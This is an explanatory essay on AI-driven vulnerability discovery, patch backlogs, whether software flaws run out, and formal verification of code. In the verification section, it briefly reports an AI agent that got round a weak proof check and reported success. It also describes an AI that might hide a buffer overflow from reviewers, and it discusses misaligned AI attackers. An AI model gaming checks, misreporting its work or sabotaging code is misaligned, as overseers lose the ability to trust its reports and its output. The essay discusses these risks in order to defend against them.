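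These results probably understate what a scan would find in other projects. Developers had already used AI tools to clear a few hundred bugs from curl, and curl's team had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. The amount of checking the results needed is more likely to be typical. According to CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), maintainers may need hours or days to evaluate a single report, and reports of serious flaws are mixed in with junk.

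VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticizes the whole scheme more harshly. VulnCheck, a security company, counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. This figure covers entries marked as fixed in the public ledger, so it is narrower than the dashboard's 629. VulnCheck also takes the sharp rise in duplicates to mean that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first. That seems to be a misreading, since Anthropic uses the label when two of its own findings are the same bug.

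VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. Either most of the flaws are of little use to criminals, or criminals have easier options. In both cases, the immediate risk from human attackers is smaller than the number of unpatched reports suggests. The low exploitation count is weaker evidence about the risk from a more capable AI attacker, which might find uses for flaws that criminals ignore.

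### Firms that repair their own code

Companies fix vulnerabilities much faster when they own the code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Across all versions, it fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with a record of 31 the year before, according to Elektroniktidningen. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its scanning and patching product, had used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is more than three times the number of known patches for all of Anthropic's open-source findings by November.

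Anthropic did not break down the 2,100 by severity, so the work behind the two totals may not have been equally difficult. Still, its explanation for the difference is plausible: a company can order its own engineers to fix a flaw today, while someone who finds a flaw in open-source code has to write to a volunteer and wait. If that is the reason, much of the delay depends on who is responsible for the code and whether anyone pays them, and models that write better patches will not remove that part of the delay.

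### From release to installation

Once a patch exists, organisations still take weeks to install it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's annual report on data breaches fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations have the strongest reason to fix these flaws, so the figures for other flaws may well be worse.

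Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion of the underlying records for Qualys, which sells patching tools. He counted each flaw on each machine as one case. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalogue, 35 per cent of these cases were still open, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. About 9 per cent, or 47 million cases, showed no sign of ever closing.

Abbasi found that the typical time from detecting a case to closing it had stayed at nine days. This is consistent with Verizon's 43 days if organisations update most machines quickly and then take weeks to update the last few. Defenders also fixed more cases than in any previous year. They fell behind because the number of cases rose by 78 per cent in one year and nearly eightfold in four.

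Attackers often move faster than repairs. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, told TechTarget that by some measures, attackers now begin exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before defenders know it exists. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could greatly lower that average, so it doesn't mean that most published flaws were already in use. But when attackers do exploit a flaw before defenders know about it, even instant installation of a repair would come too late for the first victims. Defenders could protect them only by finding the flaw first, which is the strongest argument for using AI to search for flaws despite the queues that follow.

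### Devices that rarely get patched

One of the most serious flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections and checks that a website or device is genuine. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge certificates and impersonate a bank. The maintainers of wolfSSL have fixed it, but billions of devices use the library. According to The Next Web, these include vehicles and industrial control systems. If a manufacturer still supports a device, it has to put the corrected library into the device's software, test the result and release an update, which the owner then has to install.

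Many devices rarely get repairs quickly. Industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and open valves, can stay in service for decades, and updating one may mean stopping the plant. Hospitals generally have to wait for the manufacturer of a scanner or an infusion pump to approve an update, because a change that makes the device malfunction could hurt a patient. Home routers are simpler to update, but many owners never think to do it, and manufacturers drop support for old models that are still in use. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings* that patching is especially difficult for critical infrastructure providers. She thought it was unclear how much organisations with few resources would gain from Glasswing.

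Owners can protect some of these devices without patching them, for example by cutting them off from the internet, but anyone who gets inside the local network can still exploit the flaw. In TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans*, the technology chief of RunSafe Security recommends building protections into software that block common kinds of memory attack even when the flaw remains. His company has a commercial interest in this approach. It could suit new devices well, but adding the protection to an old controller would generally require the kind of update its owner has been unable to install.

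### How much exposure do repairs close?

A rough estimate comes from multiplying the shares that survive each stage:

share closed = share of flaws found × share of those repaired × share of machines updated

Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of 63 flaws and patched 43 of those 54. If patches reached half of the affected machines, the share of exposure closed would be 54/63 × 43/54 × 1/2, or about 34 per cent, counting each flaw once for every machine that has it.

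Because the terms multiply, one weak stage can waste good work at the others. If 91 per cent of machines installed the patches, as eventually happens with the flaws in CISA's catalogue, the share closed would rise to 62 per cent. If maintainers patched only 12 per cent of the flaws found, in line with the Glasswing reports in November, and half the machines were updated, the share would fall to about 5 per cent. Finding every flaw would raise it to only 6 per cent.

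The formula counts every patch as correct, though experts rejected many AI-written patches that had passed all the tests. It also requires the total number of flaws, which nobody knows for ordinary software. It doesn't account for time either, so a machine patched on day 43 counts as closed even if someone broke into it on day 10.

It also gives every flaw equal weight, even though an attacker needs only one that works. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible points of entry, closing 34 per cent of the openings at random would leave an intruder with more than a 99.8 per cent chance of finding a way in. Real gaps are less random, because the same neglected machines tend to miss every update. Some organisations may therefore be nearly safe while others remain open to almost anything.

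### Attempts to shorten the delay

Automatic updates remove the wait for somebody to approve and schedule an installation. Verizon's researchers suggested that the Qualys records may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that no process can beat while it depends on human review, maintenance windows and approvals. Abbasi concludes that organisations should let software install validated fixes by itself, and Qualys sells software that does this. His data show that human-run patching has stopped keeping up, but they don't measure how well an automated system would do. Automation also spreads mistakes faster. An organisation that tests updates before installing them may catch a patch that breaks something, but it loses that chance if every machine updates overnight.

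Paying maintainers would address the shortage earlier in the process. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from AI and technology companies to help maintainers handle the surge in reports, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million fund for organisations that help to secure open-source software. That money comes as credits for using Claude. The credits can be used to produce more draft patches, but not to pay volunteers to read them. Anthropic had separately donated $4 million.

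Other companies are offering engineers. Red Hat and IBM have announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort involving 20,000 engineers to identify flaws and distribute tested patches. Chainguard has committed $50 million and 100 engineers, and wants to become a "maintainer of last resort" for neglected projects. This is closer to what is needed to clear the Glasswing queues, because it supplies people who have the authority and time to finish repairs. The announcements give budgets and headcounts, but judging whether the money has worked will require counts of installed patches.

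CISA, a US government agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that organisations should fix first, and federal agencies must fix them by set deadlines. Organisations of all kinds patched the listed flaws faster in 2023 than in 2022, and faster again in 2024. The catalogue may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of better tools in Abbasi's data. Patching slowed in 2025, most of which passed before Mythos Preview existed. It fell back to about its 2023 speed as the number of cases outgrew the staff available to handle them.

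## Does the supply of software flaws run out?

Defenders can finish patching a program only if it has a limited number of flaws and they can find nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker secretly knows one flaw in a program that has ten. Defenders who fix any five have an even chance of fixing the attacker's flaw, and they leave few others for the attacker to find. If the program has 10,000 flaws, fixing five gives them only a 1 in 2,000 chance of removing the attacker's flaw, and an attacker who loses it can soon find another. Researchers call the gradual reduction in a program's remaining flaws *depletion*. They have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether it happens fast enough to matter.

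### Rescorla's case against finding flaws

In the early 2000s security specialists were putting a great deal of work into finding and publishing flaws. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked in 2004 whether this was making anyone safer. Publishing a flaw does some harm even when a patch comes with it, because attackers learn about the flaw and many users are slow to patch. If the finder keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all, unless a criminal finds the same flaw. In that case users suffer a period of secret attacks, followed by the public ones once somebody notices. If *p* is the chance that a criminal finds the flaw, publishing reduces the expected damage only when

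p × (damage from secret attacks + damage from public attacks) > damage from public attacks

If secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, for example, *p* has to be more than two-thirds.

The value of *p* depends on whether flaws run out. Two people searching a program will often find the same flaw if it has few, but rarely if it has a vast number. If it has few, discoveries should also become rarer as the program ages. Rescorla looked for that decline in a US government database of published vulnerabilities. He studied four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and a version of Red Hat Linux, and found no reliable downward trend in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries. Severe flaws seemed to run out slightly more slowly than the rest.

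Rescorla then pooled all 1,391 usable flaws, although he knew this would exaggerate depletion. His fitted curve implies that half of a program's flaws would still be undiscovered after almost three years. (His text gives the half-life as 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.) That was his best case, and he couldn't rule out zero depletion. He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching faster and recovering from attacks.

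These results don't show that flaws are inexhaustible, because Rescorla had no measure of how hard people were searching. The number of discoveries could have stayed steady even as flaws became scarcer, if more people were searching each year. He also limited his argument to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw. He thought research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile, and that finding flaws might be worth the effort if developers could fix them without revealing them.

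### OpenBSD and the missing measure of effort

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* replied in 2006 with better data on one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first. Rescorla's database often left out older versions that contained a flaw, which made flaws look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead used OpenBSD's record of code changes to find when each flaw had entered the software.

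People reported 140 flaws in OpenBSD over seven and a half years, and 62 per cent of these had been there since the first version studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, too large a drop to put down to chance. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that there was one new report about every 20 days at the start and one about every 42 by the end. They also estimated that people had found about 68 per cent of the original flaws, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered. This last figure is shaky, because six of the seven models they tried did not predict the data acceptably.

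The decline was also slow. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the original flaws, in a system whose developers cared more about security than most. At that pace, a head start of six months to two years would remove only a minority of the flaws.

Ozment and Schechter, like Rescorla, could not adjust for the effort spent searching, so some of the decline may have occurred because people lost interest in looking for flaws. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined this problem using 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and smaller numbers for two web-server projects. For Mozilla, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of fixes may therefore partly reflect how many people were available to make them.

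*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a small number of known flaws may simply mean that nobody has looked very hard. The paper examines OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. In 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. The project received far more attention afterwards, and its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016.

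Longer records do support some depletion. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable with age. This is encouraging for defenders who have decades, but it doesn't show how many flaws a much better searcher would find in the same code.

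### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) immediately objected to Rescorla's argument in a mailing-list thread with the same title as the paper. Simon said long experience had taught him that other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that this was an open question that nobody had studied enough.

The first good evidence came from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by RAND, an American policy institute. It analysed more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, using the private records of the group that developed them. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its underlying flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the group's stock within a year. CyberScoop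 reports that the share was 0.87 per cent after 90 days and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

On these figures, ordinary patching does little to hinder an attacker with many secret flaws. A group holding ten would expect to lose about one every two years, and Ablon and Bogart found that turning a newly discovered flaw into a working exploit typically took 22 days.

But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (the VEP is the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it has found) notes that the group's flaws were a small and possibly unusual sample. It also points out that Ablon and Bogart counted a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, so they would have missed any flaw that a foreign intelligence agency also found and kept secret. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure, finding that between 15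 and 20 per cent of more than 4,300 reported flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Some of the difference is probably because their data covered products such as browsers and Android phones, which attract many bug hunters.

Researchers can also use overlap to estimate how many flaws a program has. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first team has found 60 per cent of the second team's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws, the program has about 100. If only three flaws appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 1,000. The estimate is too low when both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely if they use the same AI model.

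AI probably increases the overlap between the flaws that different searchers find. The curl project receives duplicate reports within hours of a release, which would be very unlikely at the overlap rates in the RAND data. A defender who searches first with the same tools will therefore find much of what an attacker would have found.

### When more searching helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. In their model, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The expected number of zero-days in the attacker's hands is

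zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

The fraction (N − D)/N is the share of flaws that the defender has missed, so it is also the share of the attacker's discoveries that still work. In a system with 100 flaws and two equally good searchers, if each finds 10 flaws, the attacker expects to hold 9 zero-days, because the defender will usually have found different ones. If each finds 50, the attacker expects to hold 25. Beyond that, the number falls because the defender misses fewer flaws, reaching 9 when each finds 90 and zero when each finds all 100.

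Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. It explains Rescorla's results, since a defender who has found only a small share of the flaws gains little by finding a few more. It also means AI could make software less safe for a while and then much safer, even if the same side has the better tools throughout.

The model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and each extra unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the overall pattern holds if discoveries overlap or if flaws get harder to find as they become scarce. More overlap favours the defender, and they suggested that discoveries by highly optimised tools might overlap more than those by people. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, the result also depends on a fixed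 system having a finite number of flaws. Any real program has a finite number, but the defender benefits only by finding most of them.

Cost could prevent that. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) warns that the most powerful AI systems increasingly need a lot of computing power to run. Defenders may be unable to afford the best systems for their whole attack surface, while an attacker can concentrate on one part of it. If a defender divides its budget equally among 100 programs, an attacker with a tenth of that budget can spend ten times as much as the defender on any one of them. Many organisations use the same programs and could share the cost of searching them, but this doesn't work for software that only one organisation uses.

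Even a few zero-days may be enough for an attacker. Suppose again that a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding each flaw the defenders leave. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where *n* is the number left.

| Flaws fixed | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | More than 99.9 per cent |
| 50 | 50 | 99.5 per cent |
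| 80 | 20 | 88 per cent |
| 95 | 5 | 41 per cent |
| 99 | 1 | 10 per cent |

The first 50 repairs barely reduce this attacker's chance of success, but going from 95 repairs to 99 reduces it by about 31 percentage points.

In the table, the attacker has the same chance of finding each remaining flaw. But the last five are the ones the defenders missed, so an attacker with similar tools will probably miss them too. If it has a 2 per cent chance of finding each, it has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the attacker is much better at searching and has a 50 per cent chance of finding each, its chance of finding at least one is 97 per cent. The same 95 repairs could therefore leave the program fairly safe or almost certain to be compromised, depending on how much better the attacker is at finding flaws than the system that made the repairs.

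### What a stronger model found in Firefox

Firefox is a rare case in which a stronger AI model searched for flaws after a weaker one. Mozilla first used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to search version 148 of the browser. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150, which Anthropic describes as more than ten times the number Mozilla had found with Opus. Opus therefore found at most 27 flaws, or about 9 per cent of the total from both searches.

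Developers are unlikely to have introduced most of the 271 flaws between versions 148 and 150. Nearly all were probably already in the code when Opus searched it, even though the browser's security had been improving for years, according to Shi and colleagues. Before the second search, an attacker with just a 1 per cent chance of finding each of the 271 flaws would have had a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance of taking over someone's computer would have been lower, because browsers have several layers of protection and many flaws are useful only in combination with others.

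Some of the increase may have come from a bigger search. Anthropic compares only the totals, without adjusting for how much computing power or staff time Mozilla used on each version. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its new model is better. But several other organisations in Project Glasswing told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, so Mozilla's increase was not a fluke. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity.

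An optimist can read the Firefox result as a sign that flaws are running out quickly. If Firefox contains only a few hundred more, a handful of similar searches could clear most of them. A pessimist can reply that Opus probably left at least ten times as many flaws as it found, so Mythos may have done the same. A single comparison between successive models is consistent with both views.

To learn whether Firefox is running out of flaws, Mozilla would do better to search the code with a stronger model than to search it again with Mythos. If a second Mythos search found few new flaws, that would show only that few remain that Mythos can find. If each new model finds fewer serious flaws than the last, despite a search at least as thorough, the supply is probably running out. If each finds more, defenders have only been clearing the flaws that were easiest to find.

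Other heavily searched programs give mixed results. In curl, where developers have used AI tools to clear a few hundred bugs, Anthropic's searches have found little of importance. A Mythos scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but Stenberg reported in May 2026 that curl's security team had accepted only one, of low severity. Of the claims OSS Scanner made in November, the team accepted five, all of low severity. Curl seems to be running out of flaws, or at least of serious ones that current models can find. In contrast, wolfSSL was already known for its security when Mythos found a way to forge certificates with it. Rescorla described a similar case in 2004, when people were still finding flaws in OpenSSH, a widely used tool for logging in to remote computers. The flaws came from the program OpenSSH was based on, and OpenSSH's security-minded developers had missed them in their audits.

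Whether hardening works depends largely on how capable the aligned AI that searches the code is compared with the misaligned system that later attacks it. If the two are about equally capable, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a thorough search removes most of what the attacker could have found. If the attacker is as far ahead of the defenders' AI as Mythos was of Opus, it could find hundreds of flaws in a program that the defenders had good reason to think was clean. Defenders would then have to search all their important software again with each stronger model, before any reckless developer had one as good.

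### New flaws replace old ones

Developers add flaws as well as removing them. In the OpenBSD study, 38 per cent of the reported flaws were in code that developers added or changed after the first version. The release with the highest rate had 33 reported flaws per million lines of new code, compared with about nine in the original code. That release introduced encryption software, which may have attracted extra scrutiny from bug hunters. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. If so, OpenBSD and Firefox grew safer mainly because people removed old flaws, and that improvement would fade if they stopped searching.

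With new flaws arriving all the time, the number in a program settles at a level set by two things:

flaws present = new flaws per year × average years before repair

If developers add 50 flaws a year and each lasts two years, the program will have about 100 at any time. If AI helps them find and fix each flaw within ten weeks, the number falls to about 10. It never reaches zero, so patching becomes a permanent job. In their most hopeful forecast, Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise say the advantage would shift decisively to defenders if tools could find a large majority of flaws and do so faster than developers add new ones.

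AI affects both parts of the calculation. It lets people write far more code, which can increase the number of new flaws even if each line is safer. If a company uses AI to write three times as much code with half as many flaws per line, it adds 50 per cent more flaws than before. Faulty AI-written patches, like those that experts rejected after the AI Cyber Challenge, can add more. But a company can also have AI check code before release, so that developers can fix flaws before users are exposed to them. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to let developers catch bugs this way.

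This check will be less reliable if the same model both writes the code and reviews it. A model that doesn't recognise some kind of mistake may make it repeatedly and then approve the result, leaving the same weakness in many programs. An attacker with a different model might notice it straight away. Companies can reduce this risk by having a different model, or a person, review the code.

Searching released code for flaws also matters less if developers introduce fewer of them. Some programming languages make whole classes of mistake impossible, and formal verification can rule out others.

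## Can critical code be proved correct or rewritten more safely?

Formal verification can prove that a program has no flaws of a specified kind, because a proof covers every input the program could receive. If the proof's assumptions hold, even a much stronger AI will not find a flaw of that kind. Searching for flaws can't provide this assurance, since defenders can never be sure they have found the last one. Rewriting a program in a safer language gives a narrower guarantee than verification but usually costs less.

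### A proof about 64 bytes

Take the photo viewer again, which sets aside 64 bytes for the name of a camera. A repaired version of its copying function does two things:

1. It reads the stated length of the name, *n*, and rejects the file if *n* is more than 64.
2. It copies the name one byte at a time, putting byte *i* into position *i*, for each *i* from 0 to *n* − 1.

The specification might be that the function writes only to positions 0 to 63, whatever the file contains. To prove this, someone has to find a statement that holds every time the function copies a byte, in this case *i* < *n* ≤ 64. The copying stops once *i* reaches *n*, and the function has already rejected any *n* above 64, so every write lands on position 63 or lower. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and the meaning of the programming language. If a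 developer later deletes the length check, nothing guarantees that *n* ≤ 64, so the checker rejects the proof.

Suppose an attacker makes a file with a stated length of 64 and a camera name of three letters. The function copies the three letters and then 61 bytes of whatever comes next in memory, which might include part of a password. The function still meets its specification, because it never writes outside its 64 bytes. Heartbleed was a mistake of this kind. The specification rules out such mistakes only if someone thinks to add a requirement that the function read only bytes that belong to the name.

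According to *AlgoVeri* (2026), a verified program consists of the code, the specification and the proof. Tools differ in how much of the proof they automate. Automatic solvers handle only fairly simple statements, but nobody has to write a proof for them. Amazon runs them a billion times a day to check access to stored data, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Interactive tools such as Coq and Lean can express almost any mathematics, but someone has to guide them through the argument. The computer scientist Nick Benton wrote in 2006 that he had "rarely felt as stupid and frustrated" as in his first weeks with Coq.

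### What two verified systems cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part that controls a computer's memory and which programs may communicate. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, always behaves as its specification requires, which rules out crashes and buffer overflows. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some hand-written machine-level code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

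A compiler turns source code into the instructions a processor runs, and a faulty one can introduce flaws into a program whose source code is correct. CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy and others, comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source code specifies. It does not protect a program whose source code already contains a buffer overflow.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* puts the proof effort at 20 person-years for seL4 and six for CompCert. For seL4's 8,700 lines, that comes to about two lines per working day. At that pace, a system of 10 million lines would take 23,000 person-years, and large operating systems are bigger than that.

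The investment did improve security. DARPA's HACMS programme put seL4 and other verified components into working vehicles, including a helicopter, and hired experts to attack them. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, that the components withstood sustained attack.

### Where bugs turn up in verified software

Researchers have also looked for mistakes in verified programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers they tested. A few were in the verified compiler CompCert, all in parts that the proof didn't cover. After the developers fixed these, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no further cases of CompCert generating wrong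 code.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that run across several machines and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong answers. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, while none was in the proved protocols.

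AI-written software shows the same pattern. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of encryption and networking software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a language designed for verification. One encoder passed its proof but worked for only one of the settings it was meant to support. A step that derives secret keys met every proof obligation even though its parts were in the wrong order. Checking the software against known test values, testing it with other people's software and having people read the specifications exposed defects that the prover could not.

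According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, said his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects by testing the verified code. He sells testing, but the earlier studies support his account.

This is still a large improvement for defenders. An attacker who could once look for flaws anywhere in the program now has to look in its assumptions and connections, which are usually much smaller. Defenders also know where those are and can focus their testing there.

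### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

Proof is unusually well suited to AI because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that no mechanical procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but a small program can check whether each step of a given proof is valid. A language model can therefore guess at code and a proof, see the first step that the checker rejects, and try again until the checker accepts the result.

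In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that nobody could read it all, but the organisation that develops Lean ran it through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" in it. The checker has had bugs. But its core, called the kernel, is deliberately small, and a presentation by Lean (2026) lists several independent versions in different programming languages. A proof that exploits a bug in one version would probably fail in another.

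Proof checking helps against the sabotage that Carlsmith worries about. An AI could hide a buffer overflow from a tired reviewer, but it can't get a sound checker to accept a proof that the overflow is absent. Developers still have to trust the model, or check its work, for everything except the proved property, including the wording of the specification if the model wrote it. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent got round a weak check and reported success, so the rules about what counts as a finished proof also need to be strict.

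In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) built software around Claude Opus 4.7 that accepts a proof only if Coq's kernel does, rejects any submission that drops a theorem, and stops attempts that would otherwise run forever. The agent proved all 318 theorems in a Coq library about formal languages, while earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight.

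### What AI has proved so far

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met each one. The models succeeded on 82 per cent in Dafny, which uses automatic solvers, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. The languages had different numbers of problems, so the gaps don't measure the difficulty of the languages alone. The best score on the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

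Most benchmark problems are small. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that typical earlier Dafny benchmarks contained textbook exercises averaging 19 lines. Results on software that people use are therefore more informative, and several appeared in 2026.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which verified curve25519-dalek, an encryption library used in the Signal messaging app, without changing the code that runs. The verification took 11.4 hours and $466.99 of AI usage, whereas the library's developers had needed three people for five months. The comparison favors the AI because CryptoProver started with a description of what each public function must do and a collection of trusted mathematical facts, much of which the developers presumably had to work out themselves.

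*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a larger project, in which agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of proof, at an average cost of a few dollars per line of Rust verified. At $200,000 a year per specialist, seL4's twenty person-years come to about $460 a line. The cost per line seems to have fallen by a factor of about a hundred, though part of the difference comes from the type of code. Encryption code mostly computes a result from its inputs according to a published standard, while a kernel has to manage many programs sharing one memory.

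Google DeepMind went further with AlphaProof Code, which verified libsignal, the library that handles Signal's encryption. It verified the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. AI agents first described in Lean how the processor's instructions, memory and operating system behave. They and the human team then wrote specifications for the encryption, which led to 1.2 million lines of Lean about the mathematics and another 5.3 million connecting the binary's instructions to it. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof covers only the library, so it probably wouldn't catch extra code in the app that sent copies of messages elsewhere.

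Compiler verification is also advancing. In February 2026, de Moura noted in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Anthropic's agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and that nobody was verifying it. By November, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reported that parallel coding agents had moved CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Coq to Lean in six weeks. The agents had the original proofs to follow, which helped greatly, but the job is far larger than a benchmark exercise.

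### Who writes the specifications?

In six of the eight benchmarks that *P³* (2026) compares, the model receives the specification and writes either the proof alone or both the code and the proof. CryptoProver also needed its main specifications in advance. The AlphaProof Code team concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". It spent most of its effort on specifications, even though it had agents to draft them.

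If the model is left to write the specification, the resulting proofs can establish almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran a published method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on simple programming exercises. On the best-known set, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of those contained no statement of what the result had to be, and only 1.9 per cent referred to a separately written specification. The verifier correctly proved other properties, such as that the programs would finish running, but it had no general requirement about their answers to prove. The method did not require one, so the mistake was to report the 99 per cent as a measure of correctness.

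Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a link to a specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the answer to be zero or more, so it accepts a program that always returns zero. One defence is to turn the specification into a runnable check and test it on answers known to be wrong. If the check accepts any of them, the specification needs to be stronger.

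That method needs somebody to supply revealing wrong answers, and it can't find a requirement that nobody has thought of. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that letting AI automate specifications may give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. Human reviewers could in principle concentrate on the specification and ignore the proof. AlphaProof Code's agents flagged only one per cent of the codebase for people to review. If that means one per cent of the 6.5 million lines of Lean, people would still have a lot to read closely, about 65,000 lines.

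Proofs also need maintenance. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. Although the code had not changed, the newest version of the prover could no longer verify the proof. He expected the repair to take days and gave it to an AI agent. His company sells the prover, so he has an interest in the repair looking easy. If agents can do such repairs reliably, they remove one of the main reasons companies hesitate to change verified code. Inc. Russia reports that Apple, which has verified an encryption library, updates it cautiously because each audit takes so long.

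### Rewriting in a memory-safe language

Rewriting a program in a *memory-safe* language takes less work than proving it correct, but removes only one class of mistake, though a large one. Such a language prevents programs from reading or writing memory they shouldn't. Rust, the usual choice for replacing C, does most of its checking before the program runs. Its compiler tracks which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory and rejects code that might use a piece after releasing it. Other checks happen as the program runs, so if the photo viewer were written in ordinary Rust, a 5,000-character camera name would make it stop with an error. An attacker could crash the viewer but could not use the overflow to take over the computer.

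Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* cites estimates that about 70 per cent of vulnerabilities in older C and C++ software come from memory errors. According to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, as Android shifted new development to memory-safe languages. Google later reported a share below 20 per cent for 2025.

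Google did this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, and left most of the old code alone. It reasoned that people gradually find the flaws in old code, so most of the danger is in new code. That was sensible when humans did the searching. But Mythos Preview found many apparently old flaws in Firefox, which makes old code look less safe and strengthens the case for rewriting it too.

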